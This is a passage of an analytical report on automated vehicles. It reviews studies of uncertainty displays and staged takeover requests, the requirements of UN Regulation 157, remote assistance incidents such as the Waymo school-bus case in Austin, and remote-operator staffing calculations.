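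Kunze's display showed a heartbeat on the instrument panel. The rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog cut visibility from 1,006 metres to 91, and the panel flashed red for half a second at each increase. Half of the 34 drivers had the display. The simulated Level 3 car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for about 20 minutes while the drivers searched for letters on a tablet. Then, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, and the automation switched off at the same moment. Another car was overtaking, so the driver could not change lanes at once.

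| Result | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision during the takeover | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Time to first input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Could say whether other vehicles were nearby | 59% | 88% |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The difference in time to first input could be due to chance. The display apparently helped more by getting drivers to look at the road before the request came than by making them faster. In the last 40 seconds, the fog phase, drivers with the display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road ahead than in the clear stretch just before. Drivers without it hardly changed where they looked in the same fog.

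Drivers looked at the display for 12% of those 40 seconds, or 4.8 seconds, during which the car covered about 150 metres. That time came from the letter search rather than the road, since drivers also spent more time looking at the road. A driver who was already watching the road would have had to look away from it to check the display. Even at the best visibility, drivers with the display solved fewer search tasks because they kept checking it for changes. Kunze expects that after long periods without trouble they might stop checking, which would remove the benefit as well as the distraction.

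Kunze's next design was a display that drivers could perceive without looking directly at it. In a further simulator study, it reduced glances and effort compared with the heartbeat, and the benefits for driving and trust remained. Showing a separate uncertainty for each driving function gave drivers more detail, but Kunze warns that it can raise workload. In a sorting test for a windscreen display, people consistently ranked colour changes and animations from low to high uncertainty, and liked them best.

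However, animation can also raise drivers' workload. *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2025) tested coloured ambient light on 54 people, mostly students with about two years of driving experience. The light turned from green to yellow and red as conditions worsened. It was constant for some groups, flashed for others, and slowly brightened and dimmed ("breathing") for the rest. Flashing and breathing both raised workload, and the pattern had no significant effect on takeover time or on how much drivers looked at the road. Huang and colleagues still recommend breathing light where safety comes first, because it raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal. That is a weak reason when takeovers did not improve. Every group had the light, so the experiment cannot show whether it was better than none.

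In the same experiment, the red light appeared in four of the eight events, and a takeover request followed in only two of those four. Some groups also saw a written reason with the red light. These groups took over sooner when the request came, but steered less steadily.

A preparatory alert, which announces uncertainty before the takeover request, is a compromise between a continuous display and a sudden alarm. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) had 60 people experience simulated takeovers online, with and without such an alert. With the alert, participants felt better prepared, understood the reason for the request better and rated the request's timing as more appropriate. Trust, fatigue and stress also made less difference. Switching from an absorbing task remained hard, with the alert making it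 only modestly easier. Because the results are ratings of online simulations, they do not establish that the alert would make takeovers in a car faster or safer.

### When no alarm sounds

In a silent failure, the system misses a hazard and carries on without raising an alarm. The certainty display may give no warning either, because nothing has lowered the system's certainty. An alternative is to show the driver what the system has recognised and what it is about to do, so that the driver can notice the mistake.

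In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated Level 2 car with 48 drivers in four groups of 12. One group had no aid, and another saw coloured boxes around recognised objects, projected onto the view of the road. A third saw a green line showing the car's path over the next three to five seconds, and the fourth saw both. Each driver met six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The only clue from the interface was a missing box or a green line that ran through the hazard. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

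Wang and colleagues recorded whether drivers took over before the collision and how much time was left when they did. They also measured the drivers' brain and muscle activity and, after each event, asked them to rate their situation awareness, trust and feeling of safety.

Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded events. The interface had no significant direct effect on whether they took over or on how much time was left. It did have a significant indirect effect on success, because drivers with an aid rated their awareness higher, and those who rated it higher took over more often. But they gave these ratings after each event, knowing how it had ended. A driver who has just noticed a pedestrian in time may well remember having been alert, so success could have raised the ratings rather than resulted from greater awareness.

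Boxes alone raised rated awareness by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale compared with no aid. Showing the planned path as well lowered it by 0.45 points. The path's effect on trust was more troubling, because these drivers had watched the car fail six times, which did not justify higher trust. Trust rose by about 16 points with the path alone and by 21 with both aids, on a scale where the average was 46.

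Conditions affected drivers more than the interface did. Drivers took over about one second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. The paper's statistics also show lower awareness at night, although its discussion section reports higher awareness.

The experiment counted a response as a success if the driver braked or turned the wheel far enough, whether or not that would have avoided the hazard. The simulation then paused and skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers had 1.1 seconds left before reaching the hazard. At 50 km/h that is 15 metres, just over the 14 metres a car needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s². The drivers had also practised a silent failure beforehand and then met one about every five minutes. Someone who has driven for months without a failure is less likely to notice a missing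 box.

### If the estimate is wrong

The main objection to displaying certainty is that a badly calibrated estimate misleads the operator. The favourable experiments largely avoid this problem by giving operators more certainty about the display's errors than they would have with any detector. Kunze linked the heartbeat directly to the fog, so it was never wrong about visibility, and Wiczorek and colleagues told participants after practice how often each level was right.

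Kunze's results suggest that a wrong display could badly mislead drivers. Drivers who saw the heartbeat reported 43% trust when visibility was about 400 metres and 77% when it was about 1,000 metres, while the trust of drivers without it did not follow the visibility. The display clearly influenced their trust, so a calm heartbeat in fog would probably have raised it just as effectively when it should have been low.

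A display based on the detector's highest confidence score could do that, because this score tended to be higher in the failing frames of Yatbaz and colleagues' lidar test. Their trained monitor would be a better basis, but a green light would still not guarantee that the detector had missed nothing. Suppose the display is green whenever the monitor raises no flag. At the setting that catches half the failing frames, the display is green in 72% of frames, and the detector misses something in 11% of those green frames (own calculation from their test results). At the setting that catches 95% of failing frames, the display is green in only 21% of frames, and the detector still misses something in about 4% of them.

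Research on inaccurate information has found similar results, with exceptions. Taylor and colleagues also varied the accuracy of their voice assistant, which was always right for half of the drivers and right 67% of the time for the other half. Drivers with the accurate assistant took over faster. They also obeyed takeover requests more often, but only when the assistant gave its reasons when asked. The assistant described events and did not state its certainty, so the comparison is indirect.

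In a closer parallel from their review, Entin and Entin (1996) found that showing more of an automated assistant's workings gave the best performance when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not. But Seong and Bisantz (2008) found that such information compensated for low reliability. Perhaps this information helps when it exposes a mistake, but does harm when it makes the mistake look justified.

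The objection therefore rules out an unverified percentage or green light, but not every display. A few broad levels are easier to verify than a percentage, because engineers can count how often each level is right in fog, at night and in rain. The display can also indicate doubt without ever indicating safety, although some drivers will still take an empty display as reassurance.

Some information is useful without any estimate of how likely the system is to be right:

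| Information | What the operator can compare it with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised objects | The road or the live video | A missing box is easy to overlook among many correct ones |
| Planned path | Anything standing in its way | It can raise trust in a car that is about to fail |
| Current detection range | The distance needed to stop | The system may overestimate the range |
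| Blocked or missing sensors | The directions the others still cover | A working camera may still be blinded by glare |

Wang and colleagues left confidence scores out of their boxes to keep the display simple. Without a score to read, the driver has to compare the boxes with the pedestrians in view. If a person is hidden behind a van, though, the driver cannot notice that a box is missing until the person appears.

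Displaying the detection range can give an earlier warning. Suppose a car's sensors reach no farther than the 91 metres of visibility in Kunze's thickest fog. At 70 mph, with a one-second system delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 101 metres to stop on its own, and about 257 metres if it first waits five seconds for the driver. Two bars, one for the range and one for the stopping distance, would show before any obstacle is in view that the car can't stop within its range, and that slowing down would fix this.

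The displayed range must come from a measurement, because the sensor's rated range stays the same in fog. It also needs a check that doesn't rely on the camera, since the Tesla crashes showed that software can fail to recognise when its view is impaired. If the camera's estimate is 200 metres but the lidar gets no returns from mapped signs beyond 90 metres, the display should show 90.

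## What the vehicle does while the human responds

A car that can't stop within its detection range can slow down without waiting for the driver. This gives the driver more time if the possible obstacle turns out to be dangerous. In a staged handover, the vehicle slows down first, then prompts the driver to look, requests a takeover if the uncertainty remains, and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre if nobody responds.

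### Four stages

| Stage | Starts when | Ends without going further when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Doubt passes a low threshold, or the stopping distance exceeds the detection range | The vehicle has identified the object as harmless or confirmed that its path is clear |
| Ask the human to look | The doubt has lasted about two seconds | The same, or the vehicle has passed the spot |
| Request takeover | The remaining distance is only just enough for the request and a gentle stop | The human takes over |
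| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The human has not responded in time, or a severe failure occurs | The human takes over before the vehicle has stopped |

Slowing down has the lowest threshold because an unnecessary slowdown does little harm. A car that drives at 100 km/h instead of 130 for ten seconds because of a shadow loses a little over two seconds. An unnecessary takeover request interrupts the driver and makes them less likely to believe the next one.

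The vehicle should speed up again only when it has evidence that the road is clear, such as laser returns from the road surface where the object seemed to be. A detection that simply disappears is not enough, because the detector may have started to miss a real object.

Emergency braking is not part of this sequence. The vehicle has to brake hard whenever a collision is imminent, whichever stage it has reached.

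### What UN Regulation 157 requires

For cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for the last two stages. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h and was raised to 130 km/h in January 2023.

The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing.

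The takeover request starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car switches off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds, the request must intensify and include vibration. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example if something blocks its path.

If the driver has not taken over, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before beginning the minimal risk manoeuvre. It can begin immediately if the car or its automation fails severely. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It must stop in the safest place the circumstances allow, so a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

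Grabbing the wheel is not enough to end the takeover request. The car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This partly solves the problem of drivers moving the controls before they understand the situation, but a driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening.

Under the regulation, a takeover request ends only when the driver switches the system off or the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. The car therefore cannot withdraw the request, even if it classifies the obstacle as a shadow two seconds later. Any response that the designer wants to be able to cancel must come before the request, which is a strong reason to have the first two stages.

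The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists an adopted supplement on lane changes and the system's status after an engine start. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months to object to it, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

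### A doubtful shape at 600 metres

At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds of a takeover request, and then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². At 100 km/h the two distances are 278 and 96 metres. The lower speed therefore shortens the total by 150 metres, 83 during the request and 67 during braking. At 100 km/h the car takes 13 seconds instead of ten to cover 361 metres.

In a hypothetical case, a car at 130 km/h detects a dark shape in its lane 600 metres ahead and cannot tell whether it is a shadow or a stopped vehicle.

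| Time | Distance left | Speed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 600 m | 130 km/h | Starts slowing at 2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 532 m | 116 km/h | Asks the driver to look |
| 4.2 s | 467 m | 100 km/h | Holds this speed |
| 7 s | 388 m | 100 km/h | Requests a takeover |
| 11 s | 277 m | 100 km/h | Makes the request more insistent |
| 17 s | 110 m | 100 km/h | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre at 4 m/s² |
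| 24 s | 14 m | 0 | Stands still with its hazard lights on |

For the first seven seconds after the first doubt, the car can still dismiss the detection if the shape proves to be a shadow. If it had stayed at 130 km/h and requested a takeover at the seven-second mark, it would have reached the object 9.6 seconds later, before the minimal risk manoeuvre was allowed to start. To allow for the full ten-second wait and a gentle stop from that speed, the car would have to request a takeover 2.1 seconds after the first doubt, which leaves it almost no time to check what the object is.

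The example is optimistic, because 600 metres is far beyond the range of most car sensors. The full sequence is more realistic for roadworks marked on a map or a fog bank than for a single object.

### Hazards too near for a handover

Regulation 157 treats a collision as imminent when the car can avoid it only by braking at 5 m/s² or more. The table shows how close a stationary obstacle has to be for a collision to count as imminent, ignoring the system delay.

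| Speed | Too near for a ten-second request and a gentle stop | Emergency manoeuvre needed | Too near to stop even at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 524 m | 130 m | 93 m |
| 100 km/h | 374 m | 77 m | 55 m |
| 60 km/h | 201 m | 28 m | 20 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that first detects an obstacle between 130 and 524 metres away must start braking during the takeover request, because it cannot wait ten seconds for the driver. If it first detects the obstacle at 250 metres, it has 2.4 seconds to identify it before it must begin a gentle stop. At 100 km/h, it would have 5.5 seconds.

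In an emergency manoeuvre, the car brakes as hard as necessary and may also swerve. It may cross a lane marking only if it has enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind. The regulation requires only a visual signal to the driver, and the car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. A driver who grabbed the wheel halfway through could make the manoeuvre worse.

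The regulation requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who is crossing in clear view at walking pace. Above 60 km/h, it only has to reduce the potential for a collision with the pedestrian.

### Asking drivers to look first

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulator to test a request to look. They analysed data from 38 of their 41 participants, who played games on a tablet while the car drove itself. In one session, a gong and the words "Please monitor" came 12 seconds before each of five zebra crossings, which the car approached at 50 km/h. At two crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstacle, and a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them. Nobody crossed at the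 other three, and the car cancelled the request to look with another gong after passing each one. In a comparison session, drivers received only the five-second takeover request.

| Average result | Takeover request only | Request to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 2.64 s after the takeover request | 0.38 s before it |
| First braking after the takeover request | 2.30 s | 1.86 s |
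| Shortest time to collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 26.5 | 20.6 |

On average, drivers looked up 1.85 seconds after the request to look, and none took longer than 3.84 seconds. They braked unnecessarily at only 1 of 114 empty crossings. The 0.44 seconds gained in braking correspond to six metres at 50 km/h.

The comparison does not separate the effect of staging the warning from the effect of giving it earlier, because drivers had 12 seconds in one group of trials and five in the other. A plain takeover request at 12 seconds might have helped as much, but it would have made drivers take over at three empty crossings out of five. The simulated car also did not slow down when it asked drivers to look, so the experiment provides no evidence on combining that request with slowing down.

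In a final session, drivers received the request to look but not the takeover request. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although their eyes were on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. A request to look should therefore include an instruction to brake if drivers see a reason to, without waiting for another signal. Lu and colleagues did not test this wording.

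Asking for hands on the wheel may also help. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers who monitored the road with their hands on the wheel took over faster, and intervened more often when needed, than those who only watched.

Repeated requests can weaken a driver's response. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, studied video of drivers' eyes, hands and feet. The drivers looked up every time, but they prepared their hands and feet less after a request that no takeover had followed, and more after a real takeover. A designer can't assume that drivers will still look up after months of requests without takeovers.

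The more recent simulator study *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a three-stage takeover request (information, warning and command) on 32 drivers approaching motorway exits. The stages used speech, moving graphics or both. Compared with a single request, the staged request led drivers to look at the road and take over sooner, raised trust and reduced workload. The benefits were greatest for women and for drivers who began to take over only at the command.

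These results may not apply to a sudden obstacle. The car can find an exit on its map long in advance, and the driver can take over whenever it is convenient. Every sequence also ends in a takeover, so drivers have no false alarms to learn from. With an uncertain obstacle, a takeover may prove unnecessary, and a driver who waits for the last stage may use up all the remaining lead time.

### Slowing and stopping zones on the Dutch train

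The driverless train in the Dutch field trial also responded in steps, but the steps depended on where an obstacle was, not on how certain the detection was. Braakman and colleagues divided the area ahead into the track, a strip of up to half a metre beside it, and a protection zone extending to 1.5 metres.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A person is in the protection zone | The train slows until it has passed them |
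| A person is on the track or within half a metre of it | The train stops |
| An obstacle is less than 15 metres ahead | Full service braking, the strongest normal braking |
| The perception system reports a fault | Full service braking |
| The connection to the perception system fails | Emergency braking |

The perception system must deliver a result every tenth of a second, and it reports a failure after a single cycle without new data. A lack of detections therefore never counts as a clear track when the sensors have stopped working, but it still can when working sensors miss someone.

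The software recalculates its limits with every new set of detections, so the limit disappears automatically when the person leaves. But it keeps a stop order active for a while after the obstacle has gone from view, to prevent the train from starting too soon.

In tests, the train slowed for a person in the protection zone and stopped for a person half a metre from the track. It also braked when the team tested a fault in the perception computer. This caution caused a number of unnecessary slowdowns, often in stations, where people behind the safety line but near the platform edge triggered the speed limit. Such slowdowns are tolerable for a train that is about to stop anyway, but the same rule could cause long delays on a fast line with people beside it.

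### If the vehicle can stop by itself

A vehicle doesn't need to alert a human to avoid hitting an obstacle that it has detected and can stop for. But it can't stop for an obstacle it has missed. If it stopped every time a monitor flagged a possible miss, the false alarms would make it unusable. It can instead slow down and alert a human to look, since the human may see what the detector did not.

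Stopping can also cause a collision from behind. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 100 km/h, and its driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the automated car does. If the automated car brakes to a standstill at 2 m/s², the follower must brake at 2.2 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the follower needs 4.7 m/s². At 7 m/s², the follower needs 9.4 m/s², which is close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road and impossible on a wet one (own calculation). Slowing early and gently therefore protects the people behind as well as those ahead. An alarm that lets a driver steer past a harmless object can avoid the stop.

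When a car changes lanes to reach a safer stopping place, Regulation 157 requires it to aim not to make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s², unless national rules are more specific. If the hard shoulder is missing or occupied, the car may still stop in a live lane, protected only by its hazard lights.

When an obstacle blocks the road, the car may be safe but unable to continue. The regulation lets the car move partly into the next lane to get around it if a normal lane change is impossible and the move adds no risk. If there is no room, the car has to wait behind the obstacle.

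After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car must not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the automation only after restarting the car. The active automation can help form a corridor for an ambulance where traffic rules require one, but not after the manoeuvre. If the driver is asleep or ill, the stopped car stays in the way until someone else moves it. The takeover request therefore also gives the driver a chance to avoid this situation, even if the car would have stopped in time without it.

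A stranded train blocks the whole track. The line between Hengelo and Enschede carries regional, intercity and freight trains, and has three level crossings between Hengelo and Enschede Kennispark. The Dutch braking rules do not provide for choosing where to stop, so a perception fault could leave the train standing across a road. The train also cannot move off automatically until it has a valid position.

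In the trial, a remote driver took control after such a stop and drove the train on. Remote driving requires a working data link and a good enough view to move safely. If the fault has also cut off the cameras or the link, someone has to go to the train.

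## Asking a remote operator

A driverless car that has stopped because it cannot identify something can contact a control centre. In remote assistance, an operator there gives information or advice, and the car does all the driving. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) also lists remote monitoring, in which the operator only receives information.

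In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and several competitors described different limits on what their remote staff may do. Aurora's trucks accept only advice, and nobody can steer or brake them remotely. Waymo says its agents answer a specific request from a car, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool to wait for the next one. The car can reject their advice. Tesla says it allows remote driving as a last resort. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

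### What the operator lacks

*Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) points out that remote operators work with a delayed picture and a restricted field of view, and cannot feel the forces on the vehicle or hear its surroundings. They may learn that a wheel has touched the kerb or that someone has shouted from the pavement only from the video, if at all.

Some of this information can reach the operator through touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared displays for people supervising automated ground and aerial vehicles. Participants rated their situation awareness higher with touch signals, alone or combined with a visual display, than with the visual display alone, and rated their workload no higher. These self-ratings do not show that participants detected more hazards.

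The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo reports a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. With 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres before a remote driver's braking command can reach it, plus the distance covered while the driver reacts. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the same delay accounts for just over two metres.

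Colley and colleagues cite a warning by Cummings and colleagues that it would be unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. Remote takeover would therefore be limited to vehicles that are moving at less than 10 mph or have already pulled over.

In remote assistance, the operator's thinking time matters more than the data link. During five seconds of thought, a pedestrian can walk 7.5 metres, so a path that was clear in the operator's picture may be blocked when the approval arrives. The car therefore has to check the advice against its current surroundings. It can do this for a path, because its sensors can detect someone stepping into it. Checking the operator's identification of an object is much harder, because the car requested help after failing to identify the object itself.

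### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident that began at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, when a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The weather was clear, and the road was dry and had no central divider.

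An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no collisions.

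This failure of recognition came after the car had detected the bus and stopped for it. The car was standing still when its request reached a human, so an earlier alarm would have made no difference. The error lay in the agent's answer and in the car's decision to act on it.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No" or why a single "No" was enough to make the car leave. It also leaves out what the agent could see, how long the answer took, and whether the screen offered any choice besides yes and no.

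Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether the picture was out of date. The licence is an unlikely explanation, since Waymo says its agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines. A normal delay of a fraction of a second probably didn't matter either if the signals stayed on throughout, though a frozen picture could have. The office makes a stronger point when it says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

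Waymo had already recalled its software for a different fault around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its signals. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the explanation that the software could determine that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. This error can occur without a human giving a wrong answer. Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025, so the car in the January incident should already have had it.

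On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The query will also look for the causes of those later incidents. NHTSA does not say how many of them involved a remote agent, so they could stem from the software, from remote agents' wrong answers or from both. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In another Austin incident described in the report, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

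### Collisions after a successful handover

Remote operators were driving in two Tesla robotaxi collisions in Austin, according to the Tesla crash reports summarised in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

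In both handovers, someone asked for help and a human took control, so they would count as successes if judged by takeover time alone. A third collision followed in Houston in May 2026, when a remote operator helping a car out of a dead-end road drove it into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Electrek remarks that every remote intervention mentioned in a crash report ended in a collision. This is expected, because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Tesla does not publish the total number of remote interventions, so nobody can calculate a collision rate. The published accounts also do not establish whether delay, a poor view or a simple driving error caused the collisions.

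All three collisions happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, so a low speed reduces the damage but does not prevent the collision. At 9 mph, with a half-second delay in the link and one second of reaction time, a car travels six metres before the brakes respond. A car under remote control should therefore still brake by itself for anything its sensors detect. When asking the operator a question would be enough, it is safer than handing over the controls, because the car is stopped while the operator thinks.

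### Designing the question

The prompt in Austin combined two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Nothing in the NTSB report shows that this confused the agent, but the car could not determine which the agent meant. A clearer prompt would mark the vehicle in the video and ask, "Which signals is this vehicle showing?" The agent could then choose from "red lights flashing", "stop arm out", "both", "neither" and "cannot tell".

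| Rule | Application to the school bus | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Show the evidence and the reason for doubt | Several seconds of enlarged video, with the note "Signal state unclear" | Indirect: in Wiczorek and Manzey's plant simulation, people decided better when they could check the raw data |
| Do not suggest an answer | A neutral question with all the possible states listed | No direct test |
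| Allow "cannot tell" | A button as easy to reach as the others | No direct test |
| Keep the cautious action as the default | The car stays where it is if the answer is unclear, late or missing | Reasoning from the costs of the two errors |
| Require a second check if an error could injure someone | Another agent answers without seeing the first answer | Calculation, no direct test |

The operator needs video, because a single image can catch a flashing light between flashes. The stated reason for doubt should describe what is missing without hinting at the answer. In Austin, the wording favoured "yes" and the agent still said "No", so a leading question did not cause that error. But a prompt that favours driving on, such as "Signals off, proceed?", could lead a busy agent to agree.

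Some evidence favours suggestions when the operator is choosing a route. Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars through roadworks in three ways.

| Method | Workload, on a 20-point scale | Usability, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the paths the car proposes | 6.1 | 82 |
| Click to place points along a path | 8.0 | 65 |
| Draw the path with the mouse | 9.7 | 58 |

Requests also spent less time waiting when participants could choose a proposed path. The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience as remote operators, and the simulated data link had no delay. The experiment did not test whether they would notice a dangerous proposal. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) tested a related interface, in which the operator gives high-level commands, with 14 expert remote operators. It assessed usability and acceptance, which do not show how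 often the commands were right.

Proposing a path to the remote operator is less risky than proposing an identification, because the car can keep checking the path for obstacles as it drives. If the car proposes an identification such as "signals off" and the operator agrees, possibly neither has checked properly.

The right default when an operator doesn't reply depends on the consequences of waiting. A car that waits needlessly behind a bus holds up traffic for a while, whereas one that leaves too early may hit a child, so the car should stay where it is until the operator replies. In the Dutch signal trial, no reply counted as acceptance for readings rated highly reliable.

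A calculation shows why one answer may not be enough. Suppose the car estimates an 80% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

About one in 13 cars that drove on after such an answer would pass an active school bus, even though the agents are right 98% of the time. The car should use the answer to adjust its own estimate, not replace it, because its own evidence still counts. If a second agent independently says "No", the chance of passing an active school bus falls to about 0.17%, or one in 600. A second answer helps less if both agents look at the same blurred video, because they are likely to make the same mistake. The second agent should therefore see another camera view or a later stretch of video.

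How a company assesses its agents can undermine these rules. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time. An agent who replays the video or answers "cannot tell" takes longer, so the company should not count that time against the agent when an error could injure someone.

### One operator, many vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. This ratio is possible only because the agents do not watch the cars continuously. Remote driving takes far more people. In a simulation of remotely driven lorries (*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, 2023), losses rose steeply below 0.6 operators per vehicle, though a ratio of 0.45 was workable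 if average queues of 10 to 15 minutes were acceptable.

Queueing theory can estimate how many operators a fleet needs. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives the share of requests that find all k operators busy, if those vehicles do not wait:

P = (aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here, a is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one takes. Suppose 20 cars each send 1.5 requests an hour and an answer takes one minute on average. That makes 30 requests an hour, so a = 0.5. The last column shows the average wait if the cars queue instead (own calculation).

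| Operators | Requests that find everyone busy | Average wait in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 60 s |
| 2 | 7.7% | 4 s |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.4 s |

An operator serving 20 cars is busy only half the time, but the cars still wait a minute on average because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. If two operators share 40 cars, the average wait falls to 20 seconds. A one-minute wait is tolerable for a car parked at the kerb but dangerous for one stopped in a fast lane.

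These figures assume that requests are independent, but a fog bank or a power cut can trigger many at once. If ten cars stop at the same fog bank and one operator needs a minute for each, the tenth waits nine minutes. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many operators such surges require, based on batch size as well as average workload. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes an extreme scenario in the United States with 147,000 simultaneous requests and 19,072 remote drivers, or nearly eight requests per driver. Vehicles must therefore be able to reach a safe place and wait there without an answer.

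Simultaneous requests also make the work harder. In the roadworks experiment, the average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, and participants missed more requests, especially when they had to draw the paths. One participant wanted the screen to switch to the most urgent case automatically after a short warning. *FleetAgent* (2026) addresses part of this problem by identifying which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need attention. The order of requests about uncertain obstacles should depend on the danger of waiting, so a car blocking a level crossing comes before one in a car park, even if its request arrived later.

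Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' remote staffing is adequate, because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate a realistic value for *a*.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely deactivate the automation and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

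If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, it must first stop safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor cannot tell whether it would, the vehicle stays where it is.

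The vehicle itself must signal that a decision is needed while there is still enough time to make it, stop safely if the radio link fails, and refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has ordered it. Remote driving falls under a separate German ordinance, in force since December 2025.

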